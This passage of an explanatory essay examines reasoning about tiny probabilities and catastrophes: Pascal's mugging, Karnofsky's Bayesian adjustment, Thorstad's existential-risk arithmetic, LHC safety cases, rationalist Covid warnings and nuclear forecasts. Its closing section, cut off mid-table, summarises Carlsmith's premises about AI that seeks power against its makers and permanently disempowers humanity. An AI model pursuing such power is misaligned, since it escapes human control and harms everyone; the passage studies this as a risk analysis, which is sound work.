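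Ordinary evidence can overcome a penalty as large as the one Hanson's rule would apply to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. A shopper who reads a sixteen-digit number off a bank card comes to believe one possibility out of 10¹⁶ at a glance. Hanson's rule therefore can't exclude the possibility that people alive today affect an enormous future, but it does require evidence that they do. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends simply disbelieving the mugger, but concedes that penalising large claims doesn't rule out every long-shot gamble.

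In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested something similar in 1714. This rule justifies refusing the stranger, but it requires a threshold, and risks below the threshold can add up. Suppose a driver ignores any chance below one in a million, and each journey carries a one-in-two-million chance of a death that a seat belt would prevent. He never fastens the belt, although over 50,000 journeys the chance of such a death is about 2.5%.

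Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that the rule also depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. An even chance of ten more happy years is far above any sensible threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who lists them separately will ignore them all and see no reason to accept the offer.

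Another way out is to put a ceiling on how much value an outcome can have. Each extra life then adds less as the number of lives grows, so the stranger gains nothing by adding arrows to the number. But this conflicts with the rationalists' idea that a death counts the same however many others die with it. It also makes decisions depend on remote events. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world could already be close to the ceiling. In that case, as Beckstead and Thomas observe, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value.

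They argue that some such cost is unavoidable. In their example, God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and continues, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap seems worth taking. After about 700 swaps, the ticket has only an even chance of working. After 50,000, it promises a number of years with 50,000 zeros but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the man dies that night.

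On a timid theory of value, one of these swaps is not worth taking, however large the new payoff, because it slightly lowers the probability of winning. On a reckless theory, every swap is worth taking. The only other possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. That means giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

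Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) accepts recklessness, or something very close to it, under the name of fanaticism. He imagines a donor with $2,000. She can spend it on bed nets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson holds that it is the better choice, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

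Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a finding that jurors are just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let present choices depend on irrelevant facts, including events in ancient Egypt. But accepting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good, which brings back Pascal's original wager.

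Every known answer to the mugger has some strange consequence, so failing to refute him is not much of a reason to pay him. The puzzle also arises at probabilities like one in 10²¹, so it is no argument against ordinary precautions such as insuring a house against a 1-in-500 chance of fire.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky's objection was more practical. He thought that people who multiplied rough guesses together miscalculated expected value because they ignored how unreliable the guesses were.

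BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by readers' scores, has a small version of the same problem, because a beer with three reviews may average five stars by luck. Its formula in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 when Karnofsky wrote. A beer with three perfect reviews is then rated 3.97, below a beer with two hundred reviews averaging 4.75, which is rated 4.70.

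Karnofsky applied this correction to estimates of how much good an action does, and Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics. Call the true value of the action v. Experience suggests that most actions achieve little, so the prior for v is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation σₚ. Someone then estimates the value as X. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and its error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σₑ. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of each v is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood:

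exp(−v²/2σₚ²) × exp(−(X − v)²/2σₑ²)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, and its mean is at its peak. The peak is the value of v at which the slope is zero:

v/σₚ² = (X − v)/σₑ²

Solving for v gives the mean:

posterior mean = X · σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₑ²)

The fraction after X is the share of the estimate that a reasonable person should keep. Suppose σₚ is 1 and a charity estimates its value at 1,000. If the estimate is precise, with σₑ = 1, the posterior mean is 500. If the error is as large as the estimate, with σₑ = 1,000, the posterior mean is 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001, which is about half a million times smaller.

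Karnofsky put the mugger's claim in the second category, with an error that grows with the size of the promise. If σₑ equals X, the formula becomes X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X, so promising more makes the offer worth less. He contrasted this with the shortcut of assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and multiplying it by 0.0001.

| Claimed value X | After the 99.99% discount | After Karnofsky's adjustment, with σₑ = X |
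|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The shortcut seems very cautious, but a large enough claim will always beat it.

Toby Ord objected in the comments under GiveWell's post that a normal prior is wrong for the mugger. A bell curve falls away extremely fast. With σₚ = 1, the chance that an action is worth 1,000 or more is about 1 in a number with 217,000 digits, and nobody has enough experience to be that sure. If just one such claim in 10,000 is true, the shortcut gives the right answer for X = 1,000, and Karnofsky's answer is a hundred times too low. The dispute is over how fast a claim's probability should fall as the claim gets bigger, which Hanson's penalty was meant to settle.

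Karnofsky also conceded that he could not say what the right prior for a charity was. Choosing one requires a reference class, and people can reasonably disagree about which to use, so he admitted relying on intuition. A donor who dislikes AI safety could dismiss almost any argument for it by picking a narrow prior. Still, people should give an estimate less weight the rougher and less tested it is, and that lesson doesn't depend on bell curves. Karnofsky later explained that his argument applied to charities that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case for their ability to help, not to existential-risk charities in general.

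### How much future is there to protect?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, both expected value and the importance of future people, but objects to the arithmetic. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) begins with Bostrom's hundred million lives, a calculation that assumes a small cut in risk brings a 10⁻⁸ chance of the full billion years. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row, and even a 10⁻⁸ chance of that requires a risk below about two in a million in each century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's figure at 15–20%, around a hundred thousand times higher. The seemingly small reduction would therefore require controlling dangers in centuries that people alive now can barely influence.

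In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what the future is worth if the danger never lets up. Suppose each century of human life has value v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. With probability 1 − r, humanity gets through the century, gains v, and then faces the same prospects again. The expected value of the future, V, therefore satisfies:

V = (1 − r)(v + V), so V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

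Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries unchanged. The chance of survival rises by f × r. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the gain is f × v and does not depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. The gain is a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if it is 2%. People saved from a 20% risk face another one in the next century, so on average they don't last long.

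Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost between 12.5 cents and $5. They left out every other way humanity might die. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50–200, and when he also assumes that the money lowers the risk only in this century, it rises to $250–1,000. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

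The stakes are enormous again if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad finds little support for the claim that the period will be short. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but neither explained in much detail how that would lower the risk so far and so fast. And if new technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse.

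In a footnote, however, he sets aside the argument that matters most for AI, that a well-designed superintelligence might end the perilous period by managing the other risks. In 2002, Bostrom gave a similar reason for developing superintelligence early. People who hold this view have a reason to expect high risk now and low risk later, but they still need to show that such a system would work and keep working for a very long time.

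Thorstad's result is also sensitive to uncertainty about future risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, quotes Nick Beckstead's remark that it seems overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. If there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% in every later century, and a 10% chance that it falls to one in a million, then surviving this century is worth five centuries in the first case and a million in the second, an average of about 100,000. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 1,000 centuries. To avoid that conclusion, Thorstad has to be nearly certain that no long period of safety is coming. His opponents have to defend the 10% figure, which, like many numbers in this debate, is hard to check.

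### Counting only the people alive now

The case for worrying about AI doesn't have to involve future generations. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, then set up an institute to bring in other mathematicians. Timothy Gowers joined its advisory panel, although he had worried more about climate change and wasn't sure how seriously to take the risk of extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

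If a 0.1% reduction in risk means a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8.3 million lives in expectation, given a world population of about 8.3 billion. If it means removing 0.1% of a 10% risk, it would still save about 830,000 in expectation. Thorstad's objections don't affect either figure, because both count only people who are already alive.

Counting only the living also protects against Pascal's mugging, because it caps the stakes at 8.3 billion lives. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub wants Pascal to buy him a pint, and his argument relies on the tiny chance that an everyday act affects humanity's long-term future. The argument fails if only the living count, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving all of them is worth less than a hundredth of a life.

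The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* warns against applying the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. Many people who worry about AI put the risk of disaster above 1%. A critic who calls their concern a mugging must first use an argument about AI to show that the probability is tiny.

But even if the risk is large, one donor's effect on it may be very small. A foundation with $1 million could save 200 people by buying bed nets, at $5,000 per life, a GiveWell estimate from 2021. To save as many people now alive in expectation, a grant of the same size for AI safety would have to lower the probability of extinction by 200 in 8.3 billion, or about one in 40 million.

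Monton's rule might round the effect of a single $1 million grant, a 1-in-40-million reduction in risk, to zero. But if every donor applied the rule, they could miss a worthwhile reduction. If the effects simply add up, 40,000 of these grants would cost $40 billion and lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction Gowers had in mind. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that the case for protecting the far future holds even if people discount small probabilities.

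The Forum's entry compares work on existential risk with voting, where one ballot almost never decides the result but few people think voting is a swindle. The comparison is fair regarding the size of the probability. But analysts can use polls and past margins to estimate the chance that one vote is decisive, and the voter knows which candidate the vote will help. Donors to AI safety have no comparable data, and they can't be sure that a grant lowers the risk, since the Singularity Institute began by trying to hasten AI.

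Under Karnofsky's formula, if the error in the estimate has ten times the standard deviation of the prior, the estimate shrinks to about 1% of its original value. The foundation would then need an estimate of about one in 400,000, instead of one in 40 million, for the grant to match the bed nets.

Governments can affect the risk much more than a single donor can. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a treaty removes a tenth of it, the treaty saves over eight million people in expectation. If the risk is one in a million, it saves about 800, and the losses from slowing down a useful technology could easily exceed the benefit.

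## Three earlier alarms: the Large Hadron Collider, Covid-19 and nuclear war in 2022

Nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance of extinction by AI against an outcome. But rationalists and people close to them have used the same methods on three earlier dangers, of which only Covid-19 became a disaster. In 2008 three researchers at Oxford questioned the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. In early 2020 rationalist bloggers warned their readers about the new coronavirus, and in October 2022 a group of forecasters calculated the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London.

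### The collider and its safety case

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides beams of protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. People feared it might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. First, empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and a collision could tip a small region into a lower one. The resulting bubble would expand at the speed of light and leave nowhere fit for life. Second, a collision might produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing an extra type of quark, which could convert every atomic nucleus it met until the whole planet was made of the same matter. Third, a collision might produce a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth.

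Physicists' main answer was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth and the Moon, many of them at far higher energies than any accelerator can reach, and have destroyed neither. This argument is incomplete because the debris flies off at high speed when a cosmic ray hits something at rest, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris, which has more time to interact with the Earth.

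In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against the risk that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. First, several theories imply that a tiny black hole evaporates almost at once. Second, a black hole that didn't evaporate could be dangerous when made in a collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely for a black hole that can't evaporate. Third, if both arguments fail, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or others like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰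 at an Oxford conference.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, objected that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then:

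P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure of 10⁻⁹, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Replacing the report's figure with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ therefore still gives one in a million.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Careful physicists also make large mistakes, even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

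Safety arguments for colliders are also long. An influential one for the RHIC, an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York State, took about 30 steps and put the risk from strangelets below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

### A correction that needed correcting

The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument for its safety. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so we would see a long history of survival even if planet-destroying disasters were common and the Earth had been very lucky.

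Tegmark and Bostrom proposed using the date of the Earth's formation instead. If disasters regularly sterilised regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen at most about once per billion years in any one place. The Brookhaven physicists had suggested that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by 10³ gives an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

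The physicist Adrian Kent replied the same month, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that this argument contained a fundamental error. If the danger to a planet begins only when the planet forms, and is constant from then on, planets that form late are as likely to survive to a given age as those that form early, so we can't infer the size of the danger from the Earth's age. This objection is strong for asteroids, but weaker for the decay of empty space, which would stop planets from forming later in the affected region. Tegmark and Bostrom also had separate evidence against strangelets and black holes, since none of the other planets has collapsed. Kent's second objection, which is harder to answer, was that the Brookhaven physicists had said the factor of a thousand might be only ten on cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

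In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), Kent complained that physicists were calling risks small without asking how small they had to be. With six billion people alive, a 10⁻¹² risk per year of killing everyone is equivalent to 0.006 expected deaths a year, a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.6, and the strangelet limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 12. Kent thought even the smallest of these figures was not clearly reassuring, because the disaster would also prevent all future generations.

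This history supports Ord and colleagues much better than the collider's later record does. The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009 and the Earth survived, but survival was 99.9999% likely even at a risk of one in a million, and nobody would have been left to report the Earth's destruction.

### Whether the formula could justify alarm about anything

We can't be certain that any argument for the safety of dropping a pencil is sound either, so the formula might seem to forbid dropping pencils. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. But the risks cancel only if they are exactly equal, and the similar reply to Pascal's mugger has the same weakness.

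A better answer starts from P(X|not A), which is the risk that remains when the safety argument is set aside. A safety argument can contain an algebra error and still reach a true conclusion. The remaining risk is negligible for the pencil, because nobody has proposed a way in which it could end the world. Physicists had described three ways in which the collider could, though all were speculative.

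The one-in-a-thousand figure for this remaining risk is a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it. The man in titotal's Yellowstone example, who guessed 5% out of humility, would get a total risk of 1 in 20,000 if he guessed 5% here too. Someone who thought the remaining risk was one in a billion would get one in a billion overall. The formula exposes an assumption hidden in the safety report, but Ord and colleagues admit that the remaining risk is the hardest term to estimate.

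Independent arguments reduce the problem. If a second safety argument also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the illustrative total falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument work this way, although they share some physics and so are not fully independent.

Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

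They thought it overconfident to assume, without an argument, that the risk of disaster would be below 0.15% if the safety case was flawed. The risk would have to be that low if society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider and the safety case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. They did not say that the collider was likely to destroy anything, but they wanted people from outside physics to help with further analysis before the experiment relied on the latest report. That was a reasonable request, but cancelling the collider would have needed more support than a guess about the risk if the safety case was flawed.

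The formula does little to help anyone exaggerate the risk from AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price considers whether a concern for tiny probabilities would prohibit almost everything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. At those levels the correction hardly matters, and it lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument makes extinction 99% likely, has a 20% chance of being flawed, and leaves a 10% risk if it is. The total is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. People who are nearly certain that AI will cause extinction therefore have as much reason to allow for their own mistakes as physicists who are nearly certain that an experiment is safe.

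### Covid-19: what rationalists said, and when

On 26 January 2020, Matthew Barnett told effective altruists in *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak* that the new coronavirus had a more than 2% chance of killing over 50 million people within a year. There were 2,808 confirmed cases at the time, and he knew his estimate would sound alarmist. His reasons were that people could apparently spread the virus before they had symptoms, each case seemed to infect about 2.6 others, few people were immune and no treatment existed. None of the recent outbreaks he checked, including SARS, swine flu and Ebola, had the same combination.

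A commenter offered to bet at even odds that confirmed Covid-19 deaths in 2020 would not exceed 10,000. A friend took the bet on 30 January, and within about a week the commenter thought he would probably lose. The official count for the year was about 1.8 million.

Barnett's warning was right, but parts of his model were wrong. He later wrote that he had overestimated how deadly the virus was because he hadn't allowed enough for uncounted mild cases. He had also fitted the Chinese figures with an exponential curve in which cases grew by nearly half every day. The curve matched January well, but if extended, it predicted that everyone on Earth would be infected by about 4 March. He gave 50 million deaths only a 2% chance, so the fact that they didn't happen counts for very little against him.

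The best-known rationalist warning, Jacob Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), came a month later, on 27 February. It compared the public to people in a psychology experiment who stay in a room filling with smoke because nobody else gets up. Falkovich said he had sold 10% of his shares and started buying respirators and beans around 17 February, after Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. He put the cost of a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes at $100, and credited rationality with teaching people to react in time.

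Yarrow Bouchard, in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, calls this credit a myth and sets the community's posts against what others were saying.

| Date in 2020 | Rationalists and effective altruists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26 January | Barnett warns of a possible global disaster | 37% of Americans polled are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| 2 February | | The New York Times reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic |
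| 17 February | Yudkowsky asks why markets are calm, and Falkovich sells shares | |
| 25 February | LessWrong users discuss when to cancel a workshop | The US Centers for Disease Control warns of severe disruption, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 27–28 February | Falkovich publishes his essay, and LessWrong reposts it | |

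LessWrong's own members had reached a similar verdict. *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, posted on 3 April 2020, found six posts about the virus up to 20 February and a surge only after 27 February, about a week after the stock market reacted. A later reviewer on LessWrong compared Falkovich's essay with a month of New York Times coverage and judged it roughly in step with the newspaper. The reviewer valued the essay mainly for telling other rationalists that they were allowed to act.

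Counting posts on one website misses some early warnings. Barnett's warning appeared first on the Effective Altruism Forum, and several people said they had prepared privately without writing about it. An Australian emergency-department worker reported that LessWrong was consistently two or three days ahead of the hospital's managers. Dominic Cummings, then one of the most powerful people in the British government, credited the community with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy, though a commenter pointed out to Bouchard that this mainly shows what Cummings was reading.

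Others in or near the community were late. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On "armchair epidemiology"*, recalls that on 4 February he told a friend the risk from ordinary flu was "much much greater". He later wished he had told the friend to stock up, sell shares and get his parents somewhere safe. David Manheim had pushed for better pandemic preparation for years, but he admits in *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* that he was slow to see the scale of the threat and was wrong about some things he could have known. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher and effective altruist, said in April 2020 that many effective altruists had been comfortably ahead of most non-experts. He also complained that they were spending time rediscovering what was in epidemiology textbooks, and that those who knew the subject best were the most put off by them.

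A few rationalists were up to a month early, but the community as a whole was about as early as attentive newspaper readers. That is a respectable record, but far from a special ability to foresee disasters.

### Alexander's 10% argument

In April 2020 Scott Alexander argued that it had never been necessary to foresee the disaster. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) reports that on 20 February superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, as there were. Alexander gave his own conduct a B-minus. He thought the press had failed in another way, by hearing that a disaster was unlikely and telling readers not to worry. Even if the chance was only 10%, he argued, the press should have run headlines giving a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands and shut people in their homes for months.

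His model was a survey on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of the forum's frequent users had paid to have their brains frozen after death. The frequent users gave the procedure a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in it said 15%. The frequent users thought a 12% chance of a very long life was worth the price.

At a 10% chance of a pandemic, Falkovich's $100 of supplies are worth buying if they would save the household more than $1,000 in a pandemic. The threshold is actually lower, because the family can eat the beans even if no pandemic comes. Someone who prepares this way for ten separate 10% risks spends $1,000 and can expect to need the supplies once. The other nine preparations will look foolish, even though making them was not a mistake. A forecaster whom UnHerd interviewed that spring said governments should likewise prepare for the 95th-percentile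 outcome rather than the median.

Alexander's argument is sound for cheap precautions, but he extended it to quarantines and social distancing, which cost far more than $100. A 10% chance may have justified those too, but showing that requires another calculation that includes lost income and schooling. In the comments on Falkovich's essay, several LessWrong readers predicted that the reaction would do more damage than the virus. They underestimated the virus but were right that a reaction can be expensive.

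Alexander also praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people in February 2020 to prepare. In 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola and quoted an official projection of a million cases by the end of that year, but there were about 30,000. Alexander didn't count this as a failed prediction, because she had said only that the epidemic might be that bad and her kind of warning may have helped to contain it. That is fair to Tufekci, but the same reasoning would excuse any alarmist. For the defence to work, she would have to attach a probability to each warning, so that others could check her calibration over many of them.

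### The chance of a nuclear weapon on London

Seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, its nuclear threats had people in the West wondering whether to leave the big cities. Nelson and Montgomery (2022) wrote in *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* that estimates of the chance of nuclear war had "mushroomed". Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a good record on shorter-range questions, gave one such estimate on 3 October. Seven members estimated the probability of three steps, each on the assumption that the previous one had happened.

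| Step | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Group's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month | 0.1% | 27% | 5.3% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine within another month | 0.001% | 30% | 2.5% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London within another month | 0.2% | 99.85% | 14% |

Multiplying the group's figures gives 0.053 × 0.0254 × 0.142, or about 0.02%, which is one chance in 5,000.

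To combine the answers to each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the other five (the fifth root of their product). This gives small answers more influence than an ordinary average does. Ordinary averages of all seven answers would be 8.2%, 8.6% and 30%, which multiply to 0.21%, eleven times the group's estimate. The choice of average therefore changes the estimate more than most arguments about Vladimir Putin's intentions would.

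The group also asked its members directly to estimate the chance that London would be hit in October. Their answers ranged from 1% down to one in 100 million, and combined to 0.066%. That is three times the result of the multiplication, although it should have been lower because it covers a shorter period. Nuño Sempere, one of the forecasters, considered a threefold difference fairly normal for events this unlikely.

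The method had already caused a dispute in March, when the group put the risk at about 0.01% a month. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear expert, reviewed that forecast and arrived at a risk about ten times as high. Samotsvety replied that a factor of three came from his doubt that readers would leave the city in time, and most of the rest from how he had averaged some earlier estimates. But the October write-up gives Scoblic's probability for London as 3.2% a month, more than 250 times the group's own. This looks like a misplaced decimal point. Scoblic had put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 0.65% a year, or about 0.05% a month, but the write-up has 5%. With 0.05%, his figure for London comes to 0.03% a month. Samotsvety also found and corrected a separate error in its own averaging the day after publication. Ord and colleagues had warned about mistakes of this kind in calculations about catastrophe.

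One forecaster admitted he was uncomfortable with the whole process, because the usual technique, starting from base rates, hardly applied. He mentioned a rule of thumb of never going below 5% when a decision depends on one person. Applied every month, that rule would imply a 46% chance of a Russian nuclear attack within a year, whereas the group estimated 16%. Bettors' odds were lower still. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the forecast noted that a prediction market gave a 6% chance of Russian nuclear use for the rest of 2022.

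Samotsvety's advice was moderate. In March the group had assumed that a typical reader had 50 years left to live. A 0.02% chance of losing them is equivalent to losing about 84 hours, and the group's own range was 2 to 300 hours. It guessed that for most readers, the downsides of moving away for one to three months would outweigh that loss. But if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, the first step would already have happened, and the probabilities of the other two multiply to 0.36%, or about 66 days of expected life. The group recommended leaving in that case. Its members had set this condition in advance, and they stayed where they were in the meantime.

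Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon, but that barely tests the forecasts. The absence of a strike on London in October favours the forecaster who gave it a one in 100 million chance over the one who said 1% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. Even on the first step, where the answers ranged from 0.1% to 27%, a month in which it didn't happen favours the lowest answer over the highest by only 1.4 to 1. The group's record on other questions is better evidence of its skill, but none of those questions was about what happens after somebody breaks the nuclear taboo.

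### Failed doomsday forecasts as a reference class

Three cases are too few to give a base rate, and critics of AI forecasts often appeal to a longer list. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) places people who warn about AI in a tradition of groups that expect the end of the world. In *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* then supported similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. Recht sees the same pattern in AI forecasts, which he also regards as plans by the companies building the technology. He argues that in each case somebody extends an exponential curve until it ends in disaster, and that the charts and simulations make the result look objective. He adds that such technical language shuts ordinary people out of decisions that affect them.

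Predictions that civilisation or humanity is about to end have all failed so far, so if they are the reference class, a new one should start with a low prior. The usual reply is that nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction. Any list of such forecasts that people can read will therefore contain only failures, whether the forecasters reasoned badly or were right to see a 10% risk each time. Tegmark and Bostrom made this point about the Earth's survival.

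The reply is weaker than it sounds. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives after all fifty marksmen in a firing squad shoot at him. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, survival is some evidence that the danger was small, although for modest risks it is weak evidence anyway.

The reply also doesn't defend Ehrlich's forecast, because a famine leaves plenty of survivors to check it. Survivors could also check most other failed prophecies of collapse, war or starvation, so those failures count fully against extrapolating a trend without asking what might change it. *The Limits to Growth* is less clearly a failure than Recht suggests, because its main projection put the collapse in the twenty-first century.

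Choosing the reference class is the harder problem. In January 2020, someone who compared the coronavirus with SARS, swine flu and Ebola would have expected it to fizzle out, while someone who also included the 1918 influenza would have been less sure. Barnett came to think that many people who appealed to past cases that month had no model of the virus and just didn't want to predict something weird.

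Even a well-chosen reference class only supplies a prior. If one doomsday warning in a hundred is right, evidence as strong as the medical test's would raise the probability that a particular warning is right to about 9%. The failures of Ehrlich and others are a reason to start near 1%, but someone has to examine the argument about AI to find out whether its evidence should multiply the odds by ten, or raise them at all.

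## Two estimates from similar premises: Carlsmith's report and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, split the argument that AI poses an existential risk into six premises. He gave each a probability and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, start from much the same picture of AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

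### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's concern is AI that seeks power. A system that makes plans has a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

Carlsmith's argument is about AI with three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans. It also accurately models what gaining power over people would achieve. We can call such systems "strategic AI". Alignment is the problem of giving them goals that don't lead them to act against their makers' wishes.

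| Premise | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build strategic AI at an affordable cost | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. It is much harder to build strategic AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than a version that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Training against power-seeking may work well, and tests should catch many faults |
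| 4. Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents should give people warning |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control after a disaster of that size |
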